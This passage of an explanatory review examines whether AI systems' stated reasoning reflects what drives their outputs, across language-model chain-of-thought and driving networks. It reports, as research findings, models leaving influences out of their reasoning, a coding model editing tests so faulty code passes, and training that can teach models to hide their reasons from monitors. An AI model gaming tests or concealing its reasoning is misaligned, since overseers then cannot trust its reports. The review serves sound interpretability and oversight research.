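When the model still gets the right answer, the test can't easily show whether it ignored the text or noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu had another language model sort 15,336 such cases, and the share it classed as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The human readers agreed most with the classifications made under the instructions that gave 89%. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed mistakes much less often than Llama did, at most 16.8% of the time in any of the three groups of tasks. It may depend less on its text, or it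 may have learned to check its own steps, which would be desirable in a model that reasons faithfully.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes a study that supports the same pattern with a different method. The study measured how much of the effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning. This share rose with the amount of computation a problem needed and with training for reasoning, but not with model size alone.

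### Could the work happen somewhere else?

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that a model's reasoning happens mainly in its hidden states (its activations) and that the text contains only some of it. Wang cites research in which a probe could predict from these activations whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote the relevant reasoning. The model could then stop early with little or no loss of accuracy, so the rest of the text was unnecessary in those cases.

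Han and colleagues' results suggest caution with such probes, which may pick up the word the model is about to write. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was still at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, and rose to 85.7% one token before.

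On exam questions, the order reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. This would make sense if models recall facts early but have to work through chains of rules. However, the two experiments also used different models and probes, so this explanation is uncertain.

The necessity argument is that some intermediate results have to pass through the written text on the way to the answer. This is compatible with hidden states doing the computing, since they produce and process every written step. Wang accepts that written steps can matter most on tasks that force a model to work through explicit intermediate results, and treats hidden reasoning as the default for other tasks.

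Another objection is that extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their meaning. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning text, and accuracy did not improve. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit seemed to come from the text's meaning rather than its phrasing. But Wang cites an experiment on other tasks in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of reasoning.

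The two results are compatible. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, which could help it add 16 numbers in pairs. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and they wouldn't help with the 250-step calculation.

### What a necessary text can leave out

Even when a model has to write down an intermediate result to reach its answer, other influences on the answer may not appear in the text. Suppose a model has to write out an applicant's income, interest and repayments to decide whether they can afford a loan. Changing any of those figures changes the decision, so the reasoning passes the editing test. The model might also set a stricter limit for applicants with foreign names without writing this down. Editing the written figures would not expose this omission, though changing only the name would.

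Models do leave out influences like this. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Such results limit what the necessity argument can guarantee, but they don't refute it, because a model that can copy an answer from a hint doesn't need to work it out in writing. Wang cites safety research in which written reasoning was more useful for catching harmful behaviour when that behaviour required complex step-by-step computation. For example, a model may need many written steps to plan a break-in to a computer system, but none to act on a prejudice about a name.

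### Splitting the question into parts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to remove such hidden influences by controlling what the model could see. When asked whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, for example, the model first writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and uses the collected answers to answer the original question. If the original question includes a user's opinion, the opinion can't affect the answers to the subquestions unless a subquestion repeats it.

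They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. The table averages results over 300 questions from each of four sets. Higher sensitivity means the answer depended more on the written reasoning, and a smaller fall in accuracy means biasing cues in the prompt had less effect.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
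|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the text short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to added mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with biasing cues (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts improved all three measures of faithfulness but reduced accuracy by 4.2 points. With 1,200 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1 point, so this loss is probably real. The single context changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, but it made the model more vulnerable to biasing cues.

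The model was 79.7% accurate when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning. The most faithful method was 2.1 points more accurate than that, and only less faithful reasoning did better. Some of the remaining gap probably arose because the model answered subquestions without seeing useful information in the original question. The method also requires more calls to the model.

A stricter approach from the same year has the model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. The program determines the answer, but the translation may still be biased, and Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions.

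Reasoning models have since come to lead benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention planted cues significantly more often than other models. The paper suggests that rule-based rewards, such as those for correct answers, encourage this. If so, the same training can improve both accuracy and disclosure, although Chen and colleagues found that disclosure plateaued before it was complete.

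### What readable reasoning costs developers

Written reasoning takes time because the model has to run once for every token. Several research teams have instead trained models to feed hidden vectors back into themselves. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods with written reasoning on school maths problems. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with hidden vectors during training, CODI trains the hidden steps to imitate a written solution, and PLaT is the method the paper introduces. The table gives the average time per question with GPT-2 (a small, old model) and the accuracy of a single attempt with three models.

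| Method | Time, GPT-2 (ms) | Accuracy, GPT-2 (%) | Accuracy, Llama 1B (%) | Accuracy, Llama 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 350 | 35.3 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Coconut | 101 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| CODI | 240 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| PLaT | 238 | 18.4 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

CODI was faster than written reasoning and more accurate on the two smaller models, so readable text reduced performance there. On the largest model, written reasoning was slightly more accurate. It also did better when the researchers sampled 128 answers per question and counted the question as solved if any was right, solving 96.7% of questions compared with CODI's 83.2%. The models were small and the problems simple, so these results don't show which approach is better for frontier models.

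PLaT can turn its hidden steps into text on request. But it never reads that text back in, so editing the text of an intermediate step can't change the answer. The text is therefore a post hoc explanation of the hidden steps.

A looped transformer also reasons without writing, by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A model with 100 layers that runs 20 of them five times performs 180 layer steps per token. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes an early example, the model Huginn, which learned to work with 1 to 64 repetitions. Looping passes on much more information than writing does. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the hidden vector contains thousands of numbers. Looping also weakens the necessity argument, because a model that can take more steps internally needs the text for fewer problems.

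Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing. OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's researchers told critics that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Some critics worried less about Astra than about competitors who might copy the method and take it further. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

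Developers can also make the text less informative by rewarding or penalising its content during training. Suppose a coding model writes that it will edit the tests so that its faulty program passes, and then does so. If training penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by leaving out the sentence. t3n's *Bevor sich das Zeitfenster schließt* reports that researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere warned in a July 2025 position paper that training reasoning to look good could turn it into a facade. They also warned that reinforcement learning could compress the text until people can't read it, which could happen even if the reward doesn't depend on the text.

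Keeping the text out of the reward may lower accuracy. Young cites research in which checking each step of a model's reasoning worked better for mathematics than checking only the final answer. Rewarding correct steps is different from rewarding innocent-looking ones, and a developer may be able to get some of this benefit without teaching the model to hide its reasons. But any reward for the text encourages the model to write whatever the grader scores highly.

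## Does showing what a driving network relies on make it drive worse?

Most networks that turn camera images into steering don't write out any reasoning, so their builders add a readable part, such as a heat map or a layer of named quantities. In the published comparisons, these parts usually left steering accuracy and driving scores nearly unchanged. The evidence that they are causally faithful is much weaker. In the best-known comparison, more than half of the regions that the heat map highlighted had no measurable effect on the steering.

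### Steering from 13 readable numbers

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network on screenshots from a racing game to estimate 13 quantities. These were the angle between the car and the road, the distances to nearby lane markings, and the distances to the cars ahead in the current and neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written program then drove the car from those numbers and its speed. Its steering rule was

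steering = C × (angle − offset / road width),

where the offset is the car's distance from the centre of its lane and C depends on driving conditions. On a road 4 metres wide, raising the estimated offset by 0.5 metres lowers the steering command by exactly C/8. "The car steered back because it was half a metre off centre" is therefore a causally faithful account of the program. As in a concept bottleneck, how the network arrives at the offset remains opaque.

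Kim and Canny wrote two years later that this readable layer "caused significant degradation (40% or more) of control accuracy". They give no measurement to support the figure, and it does not appear in the *DeepDriving* paper, which never compares steering errors with and without the layer. The figure therefore can't be cited as a measured loss of accuracy from interpretability.

The comparison that Chen and colleagues did make favours the readable design. They let each system drive in the game, so its mistakes affected what it saw next. The readable system drove in traffic without collisions. A network that mapped images directly to steering followed an empty track easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the car ahead.

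A plausible reason is that steering can have more than one right answer. A driver who comes up behind a slow car may pass on the left or the right. If the recordings contain equal numbers of drivers steering 10 degrees each way, a network that minimises squared error will learn to steer straight ahead, into the car. Estimating the distance to the car doesn't have this problem, because there is only one correct distance.

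But the two systems were poorly matched. The readable one learned from 484,815 images, and the direct one from just over 80,000 images taken in traffic. The readable one also had a label for each of the 13 quantities in every image, and a program that already contained rules for overtaking. The game's software supplied the labels automatically, whereas on a real road someone would have to measure those quantities.

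### A heat map with a causal filter

Kim and Canny wanted an explanation that didn't depend on a fixed list of quantities. Their network shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. The layers produce a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each with 64 numbers describing that part of the frame.

An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one frame to the next, then gives each cell an attention weight:

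α_i = exp(f(x_i, h)) / Σ_j exp(f(x_j, h)).

Here x_i is the list of 64 numbers for cell i, h is the memory of earlier frames, and f is a small learned function. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight and uses the results to predict how sharply the car should turn.

Earlier attention models added the weighted cells together, which would leave only 64 numbers here. Kim and Canny kept the cells separate, for a total of 12,800 numbers, and found that this made the predictions significantly more accurate. But it also makes the heat map less trustworthy, because the later layers have their own weights for each cell. If a cell's attention weight is always around 0.001, those layers can multiply its signal by 1,000 and make full use of a region that looks dark on the map.

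The opposite error, a bright region that the steering ignores, is the one Kim and Canny set out to remove. They expected it, because attention has to pass on anything that might matter before the rest of the network has worked out whether it does. For example, it may highlight bushes in the part of the image where road signs usually stand. Their filter works as follows:

1. Enlarge the grid of attention weights to the size of the image and smooth it.
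2. Scatter 500 points over the map at random, most densely where attention is high.
3. Group points that lie close together, in the image and across successive frames, into clusters, and discard isolated points.
4. Draw an outline around one cluster, set every pixel inside it to zero, and run the network again.
5. Keep the cluster on the map if masking it made a difference, and otherwise delete it.

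The filter deleted 62% of the clusters on recordings from Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, and 58% on recordings from a Hyundai research centre (HCE). Most of what the unfiltered map highlighted would therefore have misled a passenger about what the network relied on.

These percentages are rough because masking one cluster at a time can miss backup cues, and the black shapes can themselves disturb the network. Masking random areas of the same size would have shown how often the shapes do this, but the paper reports no such control.

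It's also unclear what counts as a difference. Kim and Canny describe the filter in one place as checking for a change in the network's output and in another as checking for a fall in accuracy, and these checks can disagree. Suppose the human driver steered straight, the network steered 2 degrees left, and masking a cluster makes it steer 2 degrees right. The output has changed by 4 degrees but the error is still 2 degrees, so a filter based on accuracy would delete a region that affected the steering.

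### What the steering errors show

To find out whether attention reduced accuracy, Kim and Canny compared their network with two others that used the same convolutional layers. One kept the LSTM but had no attention, and the other replaced the LSTM with ordinary layers. They trained the attention network with three settings of a penalty that encourages attention to cover more of the image. The table gives the average steering error in degrees on test recordings. The last column is the standard deviation of the error across the models.

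| Recordings | With attention | LSTM, no attention | Ordinary layers, no attention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai (7 hours) | 2.44 to 2.56 | 2.58 | 2.54 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| HCE (1 hour) | 1.18 to 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Udacity (8 hours) | 4.15 to 4.19 | 4.15 | 4.12 | 4.8 to 5.0 |

Attention did not make the networks much worse. On Comma.ai and Udacity, the errors of the three kinds of network were within 0.14 degrees of one another. Changing the attention penalty alone moved the Comma.ai error by 0.12 degrees, so differences of this size are weak evidence about the effect of attention itself.

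The standard deviations describe variation within the recordings, and Kim and Canny report no repeated training runs. The 1.2 million frames are also far from independent, because most were filmed at 20 frames a second and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the Comma.ai test set amounted to 1,000 independent situations, each average would have a standard error of about 3.2/√1,000, or 0.1 degrees, which is as large as most of the gaps on that dataset.

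The only big difference is on HCE, where the attention networks did about 20 to 25% better than the LSTM without attention. But that LSTM may just have trained badly, since its average error on the training recordings was 0.57 degrees, against 0.33 to 0.37 for the attention networks. The network with ordinary layers was only slightly less accurate than the attention networks on the test recordings.

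All of these networks also did much worse on new recordings than on the ones they had learned from. On Comma.ai, the test error was five to six times the training error. Because accuracy depended so heavily on how well the networks handled unfamiliar roads, a small drop in accuracy from attention would be hard to detect, and it might become visible with more data.

The claim that driving gets no worse applies only to the attention layer. The causal filter is a test run on the finished network, so it could not have affected the steering. It makes the explanation more faithful but requires running the network again for every cluster.

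### Does attention explain anything?

A 2019 dispute among language researchers shows why the filter was necessary. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace examined text classifiers that give each word an attention weight. They often found very different sets of weights that left a classifier's output almost unchanged. If a classifier would have labelled a film review negative with the same confidence when its attention was on "the" as when it was on "terrible", a map that highlights "terrible" is weak evidence about why it chose that label.

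Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text after training, so there was no reason to think any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests, one of which gives every word the same weight. If the classifier does just as well with these equal weights, the task didn't need attention, and the learned weights are a poor source of explanations.

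Kim and Canny found that removing attention made almost no difference to the error on Comma.ai and Udacity. This is their evidence that attention doesn't hurt performance, but it also suggests that attention was hardly needed for steering. Their comparison differs from the equal-weights test because they trained a new network without attention, and the network that had attention may still have come to rely on it. Masking part of the image avoids this problem because it tests whether that part affected the steering, whatever weight the network gave it.

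### Forcing the network to choose

Jinkyu Kim returned to the problem at Waymo, the self-driving company, with *Attentional Bottleneck*. The paper builds on ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a car's path from separate overhead drawings of the road layout, the traffic lights, the intended route, and the surrounding vehicles and people. The data came from about 60 days of continuous driving.

Adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet increased its average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual points on the path. The heat maps were also vague, because the network attended to almost everything that might matter. So the 2017 finding that attention does not reduce performance did not hold for a larger network and a harder task.

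In the new design, the network adds the attention-weighted cells into a single list of numbers, z, whereas the steering network kept them separate. Each cell's contribution includes a code for its position, which the sum would otherwise lose. Because z can't hold the whole scene, the network has to select what to keep. This made the maps much sparser, and the displacement error was slightly lower than the original ChauffeurNet's.

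That result is weaker evidence than it seems that a driving network can be made interpretable without driving worse. When the researchers passed everything through z, the heat maps became dense again or performance dropped. They therefore gave the planner direct access to the road layout and similar detail through a second branch. This branch is a side channel like those in concept models, and the heat map cannot show what information the planner uses from it. The branch also has its own copy of the image-processing network, an addition to the original ChauffeurNet, so the small improvement may come from the model being larger.

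The trade-off reappeared within the new design. Adding the position codes made the maps sparser and aligned them better with the relevant objects, but slightly increased the displacement error. The paper reports "some tension between sparse maps and motion generation performance".

The researchers edited the drawings to see how the maps responded. When they removed the vehicles ahead, for example, the attention moved to a stop sign. This shows that the map depends on the scene, but a causal explanation requires evidence that the planned path depends on what the map highlights. They could have tested this directly by deleting the highlighted vehicle and measuring the change in the path, which is easy when every vehicle is a separate shape in a drawing.

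### When better predictions make a worse driver

The steering errors Kim and Canny reported and the Waymo displacement errors both come from open-loop tests, which compare a network's predictions with recorded human driving, so the network's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its later inputs depend on its actions.

Networks with the same average steering error can drive very differently. If the steering wheel is 2.5 degrees off in the same direction for three seconds at 25 metres a second, the car drifts about 3 metres to the side, most of a lane's width. (This assumes a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far as the front wheels.) If the errors switch direction every few frames, they nearly cancel out. The average error is 2.5 degrees in both cases, about the same as every network's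 on Comma.ai.

A small drift also takes the car to positions that are rare in recordings of careful human drivers, so the network has had little training on them. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as a reason why the two kinds of test can disagree. Another reason is that recorded traffic doesn't react when the car does something new.

The gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests is still large. Codevilla and colleagues warned in 2018 that offline scores may not indicate how well a camera-based model drives, and *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) repeats the point. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), complex designs now score close to human level on open-loop benchmarks such as NAVSIM, but those scores reflect closed-loop ability "only weakly". Before further training, the production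 driver-assistance model that the paper adapts could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at intersections.

The disagreement matters for explanation because a network can predict well for a bad reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the road. It predicts the recorded driver's actions better than a network that can't see the dashboard, but it drives worse because the light only comes on after someone has braked.

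An open-loop score can strongly favour the wrong network, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver brakes in 5% of frames, in stretches of 40 frames, so that there is one stretch in every 800 frames. A network that copies what the driver did in the previous frame is wrong only when a stretch starts or ends, which is 2 frames in 800, or 0.25%. A network that responds to the road and is wrong in 1% of frames has four times the error rate. In a closed loop, however, the copying network would never start to brake.

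Forcing a network to stop using such a cue can therefore worsen its open-loop error while improving its driving. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues found the right cues by intervening: they trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then chose between the subsets using either an expert's corrections or the results of actual attempts.

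In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found signs of the same confusion in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their planner receives a list of nearby objects and their positions, and a simple road map, so an experimenter can move or delete an object without editing an image. In early experiments, giving the planner its own speed as an input did more harm than good, which they attribute to causal confusion. They left speed out, but the planner then appeared to infer it from the speed limit, so with a higher limit it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian.

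Other edits showed reasons for the planner's behavior that a heat map would probably have hidden. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as though the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, the planner failed to react. They also rotated the car by hand while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. At 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The expert program that supplied the training data pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat its own rotation as a sign that it could go. A heat map highlighting the obstacle and the oncoming cars would have looked sensible without revealing this reliance on rotation.

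The planner still scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes, ahead of every camera-based or laser-based model in the comparison. But the simulator gave it the exact positions of objects that the other models had to detect, so the score doesn't show that using readable inputs leaves driving performance intact. The readable list also had no entry for fences, so the planner repeatedly hit them when it needed to make room for oncoming vehicles.

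### Named situations in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a concept layer in a closed loop and then in a real car. They claim that their system, CW-Net, gives "causally faithful explanations" without reducing performance.

The original planner, from the company Motional, generates 146 candidate paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net removes the layer that computes the score. In its place, a classifier gives each path a value for each of 8 or 10 named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new layer computes the score from those values alone. Training teaches the classifier to predict the situation labels and the new layer to choose the same path as the original planner.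 The rest of the network stays frozen.

This baseline is unusually well matched because the two planners share almost everything else. The researchers ran both on 2,986 closed-loop scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. Their table shows differences of less than 1% on every measure except two, where CW-Net did better by 1.1% and 1.3%, though they report less than 1% on all of them. CW-Net also avoided at-fault collisions in seven more scenarios than the original. The driving was essentially unchanged, but the planner was experimental and caused a collision in almost a fifth of the scenarios that began from a standstill.

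The concept predictions were much weaker. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found, was 0.31 out of 1. The classifier found 81% of the cases where another vehicle was close, but nine out of ten of its alarms for that concept were false. Its F1 score for cyclists was zero.

Such poor concepts can leave the driving intact because the planner needs only one number for each path, its score, and training rewards the new layer for reproducing the original planner's choice. Eight or ten continuous values can easily encode that score, even if they don't match the concepts they are named after. In tests on held-out data, CW-Net chose the original planner's path about 95% of the time. This looks like leakage, though some of the information may be legitimate, since concepts such as "slow" and "left" describe a path quite well. Replacing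 the estimated values with the true labels would show how much the driving depends on the named concepts.

So CW-Net's explanations are faithful in a limited sense. The choice of path depends on the value called "approaching stopped vehicle", along with the others, but that value may not track stopped vehicles. The researchers partly treat this as a benefit, because a wrong value can reveal a fault in the planner. When the car met a cyclist on a test track, the cyclist value stayed below 1%. The car stopped anyway, and the safety driver became more cautious. The caution was justified because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

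In another road test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The researchers intervened by removing the cone, but the car stopped in the same place with a similar peak, which rules out the cone as the cause. They did not intervene on the concept, so to show that its value caused the braking, they would have had to hold it low and see whether the car drove on.

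In a case that the researchers left out of the main results, the same concept was active during another unexplained stop, but further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the part that generates the candidate paths. In a third road test, the display suggested that the car had stopped because of parked vehicles. This test used a version of the system in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner without influencing it, so the explanation was post hoc. The evidence for it was that the car set off again after the researchers moved it away from the parked vehicles.

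The researchers also showed videos of the three situations to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guess, by 3.4 to 5.5 points on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the display changes people's minds, though a false but convincing explanation could have had the same effect.

### Claims that interpretability improves driving

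Some recent papers claim that making a driving network more interpretable makes it drive better. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to the training loss that encourages a network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They tested it in a closed loop in CARLA, using a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on one set of routes. On a public leaderboard with secret routes, it was 70.7, compared with 58.6 for their own copy of the baseline.

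The size of the leaderboard gain is uncertain because the baseline's score depends heavily on who builds it. Its original developers reported 69, and another team that reproduced it got 48. That 21-point gap is much larger than the 12-point improvement. The first comparison averages five test drives, which shows how much the score varies between drives but not between training runs. The car got stuck less often and hit fewer fixed objects, but it missed more stop signs on the first set of routes.

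The evidence for better explanations is even weaker. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn measured how much of each pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and traffic light the heat map covered. The average was 6–9% with the baseline and 27–33% with the new loss, depending on the town. But this measures plausibility, because a map scores higher when it highlights what people think a driver should look at. If a network ignored pedestrians, even a perfectly faithful map of it would score poorly on them.

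They also correlated the map's total brightness with the steering. For one of the network's two output branches, the correlation went from −0.22 to +0.12, which they present as an improvement because the new value is positive. The sign has no obvious bearing on faithfulness, and the relationship became weaker, with brightness accounting for about 5% of the variation in steering before (the correlation squared) and 1.5% afterwards. Their main results don't include a test that masks a highlighted region and measures the change in steering, although Kim and Canny had run such a test eight years earlier.

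*CausalVAD* (2026) aims directly at the misleading cues that cause confusion. It treats the driving context as a hidden common cause that makes some features of the scene look more relevant to the plan than they are. Causal inference has a standard correction for this, called backdoor adjustment:

P(a | do(x)) = Σ_c P(a | x, c) P(c).

Here a is the action, x is a feature of the scene and c is the context. If the recordings show wet roads mostly in heavy traffic, a network may learn to brake because the road is wet. The formula instead averages how drivers act on wet roads across each kind of traffic, weighted by how common that kind is overall. *CausalVAD* approximates this average inside the network with a precomputed dictionary of contexts, and reports significantly better safety and robustness on several datasets.

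If that result holds up, it shows that a network can stop relying on some misleading cues and drive better. However, the correction doesn't explain the network's decisions, and it works only to the extent that the dictionary captures the contexts that matter. The do-operator in the formula refers to a calculation within the model, so it doesn't establish whether the finished network still brakes for wet roads. An experimenter could test that by changing the road surface in a simulator.

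In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) left the driving network as it was and analysed it afterwards. They used dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to split the internal values of advanced driving models into concepts people can interpret. Changing individual concepts while a model was running changed its planned path. Some of these edits corrected bad decisions and improved the overall driving score.

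This is closer to what a causal explanation requires than another heat map would be, because the researchers set the named quantity and observed the output. It also suggests that a faithful explanation can improve performance, since people can use it to find and fix a fault. The better score is only indirect evidence that the names are right, because an edit that makes the car slower will prevent some collisions whether the concept represents pedestrians, shadows or wet roads. To tell these apart, researchers would need to add each one to the scene, remove it, and check which one changes the concept's value.

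## Do driving models act on the reasons they state?

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model writes down its reasons before it outputs a trajectory, rather than showing a heat map. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that what the text says has little influence on the trajectory. The clearest exception is Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, whose trajectory changes when someone contradicts its reasoning, although it plans about as well without any reasoning.

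### How text reaches the trajectory

A model's design limits how faithful its text can be. Most of the tests used models with one of three designs:

- AutoVLA is a single language model that writes its reasoning and then continues in a vocabulary of short movements. It chooses each movement by looking back over the images and every word it has written, so the text has a direct route to the path.
- ORION answers three questions in text, about the scene, the important objects and the right action. Its language model then processes the images and all three answers together and compresses the result into a planning token, a list of numbers from which a separate planner generates the path. The words can affect the path only through what survives this compression.
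- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate decoder then starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps, using attention to draw on the language model's stored internal values for both the images and the sentence.

In all three designs, as in the invented braking model, the images can also affect the path without going through the text. The architecture therefore shows only that the text could affect the path. Editing the text cannot change the path in some other models, such as OneVL, which Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. OneVL computes its path from hidden vectors that it generates before the text, and a separate decoder puts the reasoning into words. Its text is therefore a post hoc explanation, even though it appears alongside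 the path.

### Training models with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether driving models use written reasoning to plan. They generated reasoning for drives from nuPlan and trained models with different parts of the input or text left out. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. During planning, the models also attended mainly to that information rather than to the reasoning. The researchers concluded that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not mediate between the scene and the plan.

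This comparison is a reasonable way to measure what reasoning adds to performance, but Manalu and colleagues point out that it can't show whether a particular model depends on its text. A model trained with reasoning text may still rely on it, just as a steering network trained with attention may still rely on that attention.

They also report that planning in this experiment could stay strong without camera images. A test that a model can pass without those images is weak evidence about whether reasoning about the road matters. Passing without them is more likely in routine driving, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. Wagner and colleagues estimate that driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset.

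### Rewriting a finished model's reasons

Manalu and colleagues edited the text of trained models while keeping the images the same. They deleted the text or replaced it with an equal length of dots. They also changed the stated decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a template, or substituting a decision from another scene. For example, a rewrite might change nudging left around a truck to nudging right.

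For each edit, they measured the average displacement between the new path and the model's original path, then subtracted the displacement that a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking. They tested the models on DriveLM, which has 799 city scenes from nuScenes, or on PhysicalAI-AV, which has 349 real driving events.

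| Model and data | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

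Removing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning changed its path a lot, but giving it a decision from an unrelated scene hardly changed the path. This is probably because AutoVLA learned to plan after a passage of reasoning, so a missing passage is unfamiliar. An experimenter who only deleted the text would have greatly overestimated how much AutoVLA relies on its reasons.

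Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Contradicting its stated decision moved its path by 14 to 19% of the blanking effect, but deleting the sentence stating it moved the path barely more than paraphrasing did. The text can therefore influence the path, but the model doesn't need it, probably because it can get the same decision from the images.

Comparing these effects with the effect of blanking the cameras may understate them, because blanking is such a drastic change. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 planned to move half a metre to the left, and the text was edited to half a metre to the right. A car that followed the edit exactly would finish 1 metre from its original end point. Blanking moved the end point by 9.3 metres on average, so following the edit exactly would score only about 11%. If the edit were for a moving car to stop, a path that followed it could differ from the original by tens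 of metres. The three changes of decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's end point by 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, but these averages mix large and small edits and don't show whether the car moved in the direction given in the edited text. Comparing each new path with the edited text would be more informative.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on what the cameras show. They erased the object a model had named as its reason, then let the model write new text and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models name objects because they detect them.

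However, the path didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The paper gives no rate for such mismatches.

### Left, right and bends in the road

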